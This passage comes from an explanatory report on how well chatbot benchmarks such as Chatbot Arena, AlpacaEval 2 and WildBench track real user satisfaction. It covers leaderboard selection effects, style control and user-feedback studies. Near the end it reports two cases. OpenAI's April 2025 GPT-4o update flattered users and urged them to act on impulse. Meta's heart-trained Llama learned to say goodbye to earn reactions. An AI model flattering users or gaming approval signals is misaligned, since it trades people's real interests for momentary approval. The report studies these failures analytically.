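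Most conversations don't produce a vote. In mid-2026 Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some of those conversations were probably with a single model, so there was nothing to vote on. In the others, people with a strong opinion may be more likely to vote than people who found both answers acceptable.

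The share of Chatbot Arena requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the Russian share rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. WildBench kept only English conversations, so the overall Arena ranking increasingly reflects requests that WildBench excludes. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. The Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so users cannot ask a model to summarise a long report.

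Voters don't have to check anything before they choose, and in the test by Chiang and colleagues they agreed with fact-checking experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other. Thousands of votes average out voters' random mistakes, but they don't correct for an error in a chatbot's answer that most voters miss.

### Private testing and the best of several versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, reported that the Arena let developers enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the version they preferred. To find out how common this was, the researchers ran 5,864 scripted battles from January to March 2025, using prompts that asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. The replies from models with names like "goose", "gaia" and "deep-inertia" identified Meta as the developer.

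The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for questions about images. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and entered its own private versions for the study.

Choosing the best of several scores raises the published rating even if all the versions are identical, because each score is only an estimate. When a model faces opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its rating after $n$ votes is roughly

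$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} = \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of a model's score is 6.3 points. Suppose a developer enters ten copies of a model whose true rating is 1200 and publishes the best score. The copies' scores will vary around 1200 by chance. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 1200 + 1.54 × 6.3 = 1210.

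In practice the versions differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed scores vary for two reasons, and the total spread is

$$\sqrt{20^2 + 6.3^2} = 21.0$$

The best of ten now scores about 1.54 × 21.0 = 32 points above the average version. Only about 3 of those points are luck. The other 29 are there because the developer has found a version that voters really do prefer. The same calculation for other numbers of versions gives:

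| Versions tested | Gain if identical | Gain if they differ | Luck included in that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a much larger figure. In its simulation, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. An appendix contradicts this, describing the same simulation as showing a gain of 50 points from twenty versions. The scores of one model's versions would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second.

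In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily and that the plot had nothing to do with actual Arena data. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table for identical versions and not far from the 18 that the researchers' own approximate formula gives. The two sides therefore roughly agree about the effect of luck, but they disagree about how much a developer gains when the versions are different and whether that gain is a problem.

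The Cohere researchers also tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of their model Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was ordinary noise and that the confidence intervals overlapped (±27 for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower). But a developer who publishes the higher-scoring copy still gains those four places. An interval of ±27 suggests only about 600 votes, however. With 3,000 votes each, two identical copies would typically finish about 7 points apart.

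Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the scores of versions had a standard deviation of 65 points, two versions would differ by 73 points on average. A standard deviation of 27 would give an average difference of 30, which is much closer to the 38 observed. One pair isn't conclusive, but a gain of 100 points from ten versions looks too high.

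LMArena argues that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. This is mostly right if the aim is to predict votes, since gains from luck fade as new votes come in and real differences remain. The argument is less convincing if the aim is to serve users, because a developer who picks the best of 27 versions by Arena score gets the one that appeals most to Arena voters, which may not be the one that helps most people.

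The operators also rejected the charge of favouritism. They said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark its score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't stop developers from selecting the version that appeals most to voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended more, including a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and permanent publication of every score.

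None of this explains the original correlations of 0.98 for AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. Both were calculated with Arena ratings from the first half of 2024, and the scripted battles date from 2025. The researchers suspect that the practice is older, because two Gemini models reached the top of the leaderboard within a week in November 2024, but that was also after both benchmarks had appeared. Scripted battles could more easily have affected comparisons with Arena rankings from 2025.

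### What developers learn from the requests

Developers that run their models on their own servers receive all the requests that Arena visitors send to those models. Other developers can ask for 20% of the data from battles involving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

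LMArena criticised an earlier version of the paper for giving the share of open models as 8.8% and leaving out families such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena's own figure was 40.9%. The revised paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, so little of that disagreement remains. LMArena says the shares are unequal because it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

Arena requests are useful to a developer because many of them are repeated. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from the 197,217 single-turn requests that Cohere received through the Arena cut each month's total by an average of 20%. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company that has seen one month's requests therefore has a fair idea of what its models will be tested on the next month.

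To estimate how much this could help, the Cohere researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested each version against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's requests, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Arena conversations in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
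| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. The researchers conclude that the benefit is specific to the Arena, because the MMLU score didn't rise. But MMLU can miss improvements in open-ended answers, and training on what people actually ask may be a reasonable way to improve those answers.

LMArena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 requests and an LLM judge, with no human votes. That is a fair criticism of any claim about Arena ratings, but the same design makes the result more relevant to automated benchmarks. It shows how far an LLM judge's scores can move when the training data resemble the test. WildBench's tasks come from one chatbot's logs, so a developer with many similar conversations might gain in the same way.

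The changing mix of requests causes a separate problem for older models. By April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Their ratings still reflect the requests users made when those models were active. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated this effect with four models. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on one kind of task but only 20% on another. When D left before the second kind became common, its record included its early losses but not the wins it would have had later, and the ranking of all four models changed.

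The simulation used extreme win rates, so real distortions are probably smaller. They matter most when comparing models of different generations, as researchers do when they validate benchmarks on a mix of old and new models. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly, but this doesn't update their ratings.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version came second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explains that it was a variant optimised for conversation, not the model people could download.

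The site's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

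The Arena's operators then added the released version of Maverick to the leaderboard. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who had to scroll down to 32nd place to find it.

| Version | Available to download | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|
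| Experimental chat version | No | 2 |
| Released version | Yes | 32 |

The operators said they would update their rules to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations", and according to Tech Edition they decided to score only the unmodified Maverick from then on. This fixed the most obvious problem: the rating was for a model that users of the released Maverick didn't have.

The new rule doesn't remove the incentive to tune models for voters. A company can still release the tuned model, and the rating would then be accurate. The two versions of Maverick probably had much the same knowledge, so a good part of the difference in rank may have come from the way they wrote. The votes can't show whether people would have been happier with the chatty version after a month of daily use.

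The episode also shows how a wrong rating can mislead someone testing a benchmark. A researcher who downloaded Maverick in the first week of April, ran it on WildBench and compared its score with the published rating of 1417 would have been comparing results from two different versions of the model. Even if WildBench predicted votes perfectly, it would have seemed to underrate Maverick badly.

### Style control

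Style control tries to separate how an answer looks from how good it is otherwise. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as AlpacaEval 2's regression adds a term for length:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \beta_3 s_3 + \beta_4 s_4)}}$$

As before, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the strengths of the two models. The four values of $s$ measure how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and list elements. The coefficients $\beta$ measure how strongly each difference affects the vote. Arena estimates the strengths and the coefficients together from all the votes, then ranks the models by strength alone.

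Suppose two models are equally strong, but one writes longer and more heavily formatted answers. If its style adds 0.25 to the sum in the exponent, it will win 56% of the votes between them. Its ordinary rating would then be 43 points higher, which is more than the gap between the first and 22nd models in November 2026. With style control, the two models would have the same rating.

When LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The small models had apparently won many of their votes through presentation. The Gemma model tuned with SimPO was an exception and rose slightly.

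People disagree about whether this adjustment improves the ranking, because style is part of what users want. For example, a numbered list is easier to follow than a paragraph when someone is wrapping a present, so a voter has good reason to prefer it. Participants in Hu and colleagues' experiment also strongly preferred detailed answers.

Like AlpacaEval 2's length control, the regression may remove some of a good model's real advantage, because it treats useful and decorative lists the same. It also leaves some style effects in place, because its four features don't include tone or emoticons. Style control would have corrected for the experimental Maverick's length and headings but not its cheerful tone.

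The style-controlled ranking is probably still the better guide for someone choosing a model. Most models will add headings or shorten an answer if the user asks, but asking can't give a model more knowledge of chemistry. The ordinary ranking is better for predicting which of two default answers a visitor will pick, because it keeps everything that affects the vote.

A benchmark that matches Chatbot Arena's ordinary ranking better than its style-controlled one, as AlpacaEval 2 did in the test by Liu and colleagues, may be rewarding the same presentation that voters reward.

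### Arena as a company, and its rivals

The site changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. A company, Arena Intelligence Inc., now owns it. Besides text, it has leaderboards for agents, web development, documents, search, images and video, so an "Arena rating" no longer refers only to chat.

Since September 2025 the company has sold AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' activity, through a service called AI Evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that the service's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, though this income depends on usage and isn't guaranteed to recur. In October investors led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures put in another $200 million, valuing the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

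Some of Arena's customers are companies whose models it ranks. That doesn't mean paying customers get better ratings, and the votes still come from visitors who can't see the models' names. But Arena decides which models appear, how often they do, and how many private versions a developer may test, and each of these decisions can benefit a customer.

Bansal and Maini raised a similar concern about Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. Scale's SEAL leaderboard uses secret prompts and expert annotators, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test and ensures that the judges know something about the subject. But the same experts, or people with the same habits, may also have written the answers that some of the models learned from.

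To show how this could affect a ranking, Bansal and Maini used two language models in place of two groups of experts. They trained one copy of a small Mistral model on 10,000 answers by GPT-4o and another copy on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both copies then answered AlpacaEval's 805 requests, and GPT-4o and Claude judged the results:

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
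|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The copy trained on Claude led by 81 Elo points when Claude was the judge and trailed by 7 when the other model was. Each judge rated the copy trained on its own outputs higher than the other judge did, but the experiment can't show which judge was more accurate. Claude's copy may have been better. Human experts might also have weaker habits than a language model, or at least more varied ones. Bansal and Maini suggest that companies that rank models should publicly disclose their financial interests, which would now apply to Arena as well.

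Yupp, a rival founded in 2024, tried to get closer to ordinary use by letting people use many models for free for their own purposes. It sold evaluations based on that use to AI labs. More than 1.3 million people signed up and some labs paid, but Yupp announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing because it had not found enough demand, as IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports.

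## What users themselves report

LLM judges and Arena voters assess answers that nobody has used yet. Researchers study user satisfaction by asking users directly or by inferring it from their conversations and habits.

### A test with 21 researchers

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can predict what users will like. They built MyScholarQA, an assistant that writes personalized reports on scientific literature. The user picks some papers, from which a language model infers a profile of the user's interests. For each question, the assistant suggests ways to adapt the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and the user chooses among them.

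In tests with simulated users and LLM judges, MyScholarQA beat five other systems on three of five measures of report quality. The researchers then recruited 21 computer scientists who already used such tools. Each brought five papers and three questions and spent 90 minutes with the assistant. Across 1,044 judgments, the participants were satisfied with 73% of its profile statements, suggestions and adaptations of the reports. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common problems that the automatic measures had missed. For instance, some suggestions were too narrow, some reports were too vague, and some profiles generalized a detail from one paper to all of a user's work.

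Telling LLM judges what problems to look for did not make them reliable at predicting which outputs a user had liked. Balepur and colleagues gave four judges a definition of each problem, six examples and the same information the user had, then asked whether the user had liked a given output. The test included two liked outputs for every one that the same user disliked, so always answering "liked" would be right 67% of the time, and no judge did significantly better.

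The judges may still have known something. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the disliked outputs and 30% of the liked ones. With two liked outputs for each disliked one, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.7}{3} = 0.67$$

This only equals the accuracy of always answering "liked", but the judge's warnings would still be useful, because it flags disliked outputs twice as often as liked ones. The test was also designed to be hard, since one of the two liked outputs was the one closest in style to the disliked output.

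LLM judges and real users also differed on the assistant's suggestions. When the judges saw a simulated user's profile, they preferred personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of cases. In a pilot study, five real users liked about 60% of each kind. The comparison is rough because preferring one suggestion to another is not the same as liking it, and five users are very few.

These results apply only partly to general chat. A tailored literature report depends on facts about its reader much more than advice on wrapping a present does. The judges also had to predict one person's reaction to one output, which is harder than ranking models over hundreds of requests, where random errors average out. But averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, so if judges regularly overlook vagueness, they will still overrate vague models.

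Even an accurate average ranking can be a poor guide to one person's preferences. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared individual model rankings for 115 active Arena users with the overall ranking and found an average correlation of 0.04, though some of the disagreement is probably noise because each user cast few votes.

### Estimating satisfaction with BoRP

Companies can't interview every user, so they try to estimate satisfaction from conversations. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a method developed at Alibaba for doing this. It calculates a score from a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text, whereas an ordinary LLM judge writes out its grade.

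BoRP adds a positively worded prompt to the conversation and records the hidden state $h$, then does the same with a negatively worded prompt and subtracts:

$$v = h(\text{conversation} + \text{positive prompt}) - h(\text{conversation} + \text{negative prompt})$$

The conversation's topic and wording affect both hidden states in much the same way, so their effects largely cancel out in the difference between the two. A regression turns that difference into a satisfaction score from 1 to 5.

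Human experts scored 700 real conversations to provide data for fitting and testing the regression. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and gives large disagreements more weight than small ones.

| Method | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| BoRP on Qwen3-14B | 0.80 |
| BoRP on an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.73 |
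| Qwen3-Max, prompted as a judge | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted as a judge | 0.62 |
| M-Prometheus, a model trained for judging | 0.49 |

When both used Qwen3-14B, BoRP's scores agreed with the experts' much better than the prompted judge's did. But the comparison favours BoRP, because in each round of testing its regression was fitted to 560 of the same experts' scores, and the other judges were not. The result is still useful in practice, because a company with 700 labelled conversations can fit BoRP in the same way.

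The "human labels" come from experts who read the conversations, not from the users who took part in them. The experts agreed very closely (above 0.90), partly because they followed the same scoring guide, which a language model had drafted from extreme examples. An expert can see that a user lost patience, but not that a user who said thank you later found the advice was wrong. Sun and colleagues add that the method may work less well on single exchanges without explicit feedback, which is the form of every AlpacaEval request.

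Alibaba uses BoRP in A/B tests, experiments that give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. Some users are always easier to please than others, which adds noise. A standard correction called CUPED removes the part of each user's score that their earlier behaviour predicts. With $\rho$ for the correlation between the earlier measure and the score during the experiment, the variance falls to

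$$\text{Var}_{\text{adjusted}} = (1 - \rho^2)\,\text{Var}$$

BoRP's scores gave a higher $\rho$ than Alibaba's earlier satisfied-or-not measure and reduced the variance by a further 4.5%, so an experiment would need about 4.5% fewer users for the same precision. This modest gain in precision does not show that users would agree with the estimate.

### Feedback inside chat logs

Users often react to an answer in their next message, by thanking the chatbot or telling it to try again. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for such reactions in 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. GPT-4 found satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582, together 12.8% of the total. Most complaints concerned factual errors or things the user wanted revised.

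Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them, or 88%. The main reason for the difference is probably their definition of negative feedback, which includes rephrasing a question or asking for missing information, such as a label on a chart's y-axis. Automatic detection also misses a lot of feedback, and GPT-4o mini found only 36% of what the researchers had labelled by hand.

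Praise is rare in these logs and can be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users tended to praise a chatbot when it complied with an inappropriate request. In the Chatbot Arena logs, requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

Words are also ambiguous out of context. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to rate users' satisfaction, and human reviewers agreed with its ratings in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers treated words such as "don't" and "no" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction, and a programmer who writes "don't use a loop" may just be adding a requirement.

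The logs show that a judge's verdict can depend heavily on what the user says next. Liu, Zhang and Choi took requests that had led to complaints in Arena conversations and had GPT-4o mini write two new answers, one that took the complaint into account and one that didn't. When a reward model (a model trained to score answers) saw only the original request, it preferred the answer that used the complaint 19% of the time. When it also saw the complaint, it preferred that answer 48% of the time. Users often don't say what they want until they see an answer that lacks it, and the judges in AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench never see the user's reaction to the answer they are scoring.

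Both teams also trained models on the feedback, but they tested the results with LLM judges, so their experiments can't show whether the training served users better. Shi and colleagues raised the LC win rate of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training the model on GPT-4's preferences instead raised the rate to 32.5%. Across six such comparisons, the data from real users did better in five, by 1.3 to 4.3 points, and slightly worse in one. Most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 therefore didn't require user feedback.

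Liu, Zhang and Choi got opposite results from two benchmarks. They trained Vicuna, a model with 7 billion parameters, on GPT-4o mini's answers to WildChat requests:

| Training answers | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

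Using what the users had said gave the best MT-Bench grade and the worst WildBench score. (The WildBench figures come from 500 tasks and MT-Bench's judge prompt, so they aren't comparable with the leaderboard.) The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are more fully specified, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. If so, the low WildBench score reflects a habit that could help people who write vague requests. Only a trial by users could show which benchmark better matched their preferences.

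### Silence, long sessions and return visits

Most users say nothing about an answer's quality. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply. The rest include answers that fully solved a problem as well as ones that made the user give up. Hearts are most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so they provide little information about users who want help with practical tasks, such as writing a spreadsheet formula.

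A long session is just as hard to interpret because, as Sun and colleagues point out, it can mean the user was absorbed or confused. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), the developers of the Chai app used the number of messages a user sent after each reply as a sign of engagement. More messages may well mean more enjoyment when people use a chatbot for entertainment, but when someone wants to fix a formula, a second and third message usually mean that the first answer failed.

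Explicit ratings can clarify what users' behavior means. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tested coding agents with their actual users, who sent 32% fewer messages when the agent ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Users were also 7.8% less satisfied with GPT-5, and the paper concludes that they often gave up earlier. Without the ratings, the lower message count could have meant that GPT-5 finished the work sooner.

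Return visits have the advantage that users choose them freely. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day with Meta's chatbot were more likely to be active again 8 to 14 days later. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Approval is therefore associated with later use, but the link is weak, because 10 points is a very large difference for a reaction that appears on one message in a thousand. The link may also reflect the users more than the answers, since enthusiastic people probably give more hearts and return more often.

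People also return out of habit, or because their employer pays for the product. Someone who has finished their thesis may stop using a chatbot that served them very well. Retention takes weeks to measure, so it is a poor guide for a team that changes its model every few days.

### A survey of 388 users

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI products in late 2025. They received 388 responses, of which 237 came from a second wave that they used for all comparisons between products. People rated each product they had used from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied):

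| Product | Ratings | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek are statistically indistinguishable, but the survey was too small to show that users like them equally. The standard deviations were 1.01 for Claude and 1.10 for ChatGPT, so if the two groups of ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference is

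$$\sqrt{\frac{1.01^2}{45} + \frac{1.10^2}{139}} \approx 0.18$$

The 95% interval for Claude's lead therefore runs from about −0.33 to 0.37. Either product could be a third of a point ahead, which is more than the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini.

Awan and colleagues also used a convenience sample, recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. About half of the respondents were software developers or students, and four in five used AI chat every day. People who had tried a product and quickly dropped it were less likely to be in such a group, which probably raised all the averages.

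A person's history with a product affected their rating more than which product it was. The 100 people whose first AI chat tool was ChatGPT gave it an average rating of 4.16, while the 39 who had started with another tool gave it 2.82. This gap of 1.34 points is larger than the gap between the average ratings of Claude and Llama. Awan and colleagues attribute the difference to habit and to expectations formed by the first tool. Some of the 39 may also have started elsewhere because they had different needs. A product's average rating therefore depends heavily on who its users are, which benchmark scores cannot predict.

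Respondents rated whole products rather than models. Of the 170 who said what frustrated them most, 22% named false information and 15% named refusals or filtering. Others complained about usage limits (9%), slow responses (8%) and wordiness (8%). An LLM judge can detect a wordy answer, but not that the answer took a minute to arrive or that the user had reached a daily limit.

Product design can change how users react to a model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team stopped its coding assistant from showing suggestions again after programmers had ignored them. The number of suggestions each user dismissed fell by 22%, with no change to the model. User satisfaction could therefore differ widely between two companies with equally good models, or be similar even if one company's model is better.

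### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 within days of its release, although users had liked it in tests. The company described what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted days after the release, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May. The updated GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

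OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score well on several reward signals. These signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

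An invented example shows how such a change can tip the balance. Suppose an honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from users' thumbs, and a flattering answer gets 7 and 9:

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 7.6 |

With the larger weight, training favours flattery even though the main signal still prefers honesty. OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

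Before the release, the automated evaluations "generally looked good", including those of behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and which of two side-by-side answers people choose. Chatbot Arena also collects such choices. The results suggested users liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. By OpenAI's account, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports instead that the team responsible for the model's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it decided to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions.

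The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first post, OpenAI admits that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The Decoder reports that OpenAI favoured this version, known internally as "HH", because users in the A/B tests came back more often. If that is right, the update did well on retention as well as approval, at least over the short period of a test, so return visits may not be enough to measure long-term satisfaction.

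Users can sincerely like an answer that doesn't benefit them in the long run. Someone who is angry with a colleague may like an answer that takes their side, then regret the email it encouraged them to send. A thumbs-up, an Arena vote or a judge's verdict comes before the email is sent, so it can't reflect that regret. OpenAI still considers thumbs useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people also give it to advice that is welcome but not good.

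### What Meta's model learned from hearts

OpenAI gave no figures, but Han and colleagues published detailed results from a similar experiment at Meta. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart. They then used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

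| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is an increase from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' preferences. The table therefore shows that users' approval rose while predicted expert approval fell, though either group could be wrong about what helps.

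Users often add a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model trained most heavily on hearts learned to end conversations itself. In one example, the user typed gibberish several times and the model said goodbye each time. This model also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

The other visible change was a more cheerful tone. Reply length hardly changed (−2%), so a length correction like AlpacaEval 2's would not have detected the shift. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Users give hearts to replies that please them, and a false reply can please someone who believes it.

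### No direct test of the two benchmarks

No published study seems to have compared models' AlpacaEval 2 or WildBench scores with the satisfaction or retention of their users. The WildBench and AlpacaEval 2 papers compared scores with Arena ratings instead. A direct test would need many models inside the same product, with users assigned to them at random. Only companies with large chat products can easily do this, and they rarely publish the results.

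The study with the most similar aim, *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024), asked 420 people how satisfied they were with chatbots for different purposes. Their answers had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on the study's own benchmark, but this correlation is across kinds of request rather than models. Chatbots got lower satisfaction ratings and lower benchmark scores for giving advice than for some other tasks, which doesn't show that people are happier with a higher-scoring model.

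At Meta, an automated score did predict A/B test results. A reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions across ten versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues had trained the model on the same kind of reaction. They caution that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, from a Microsoft team, reports that offline benchmarks don't perfectly predict what happens with real users. The team therefore combines them with hands-on testing and A/B tests, because each reveals different aspects of how the system behaves. Its models suggest code edits rather than chat, so its experience can't show how well AlpacaEval 2 or WildBench would predict the reactions of a chatbot's users.
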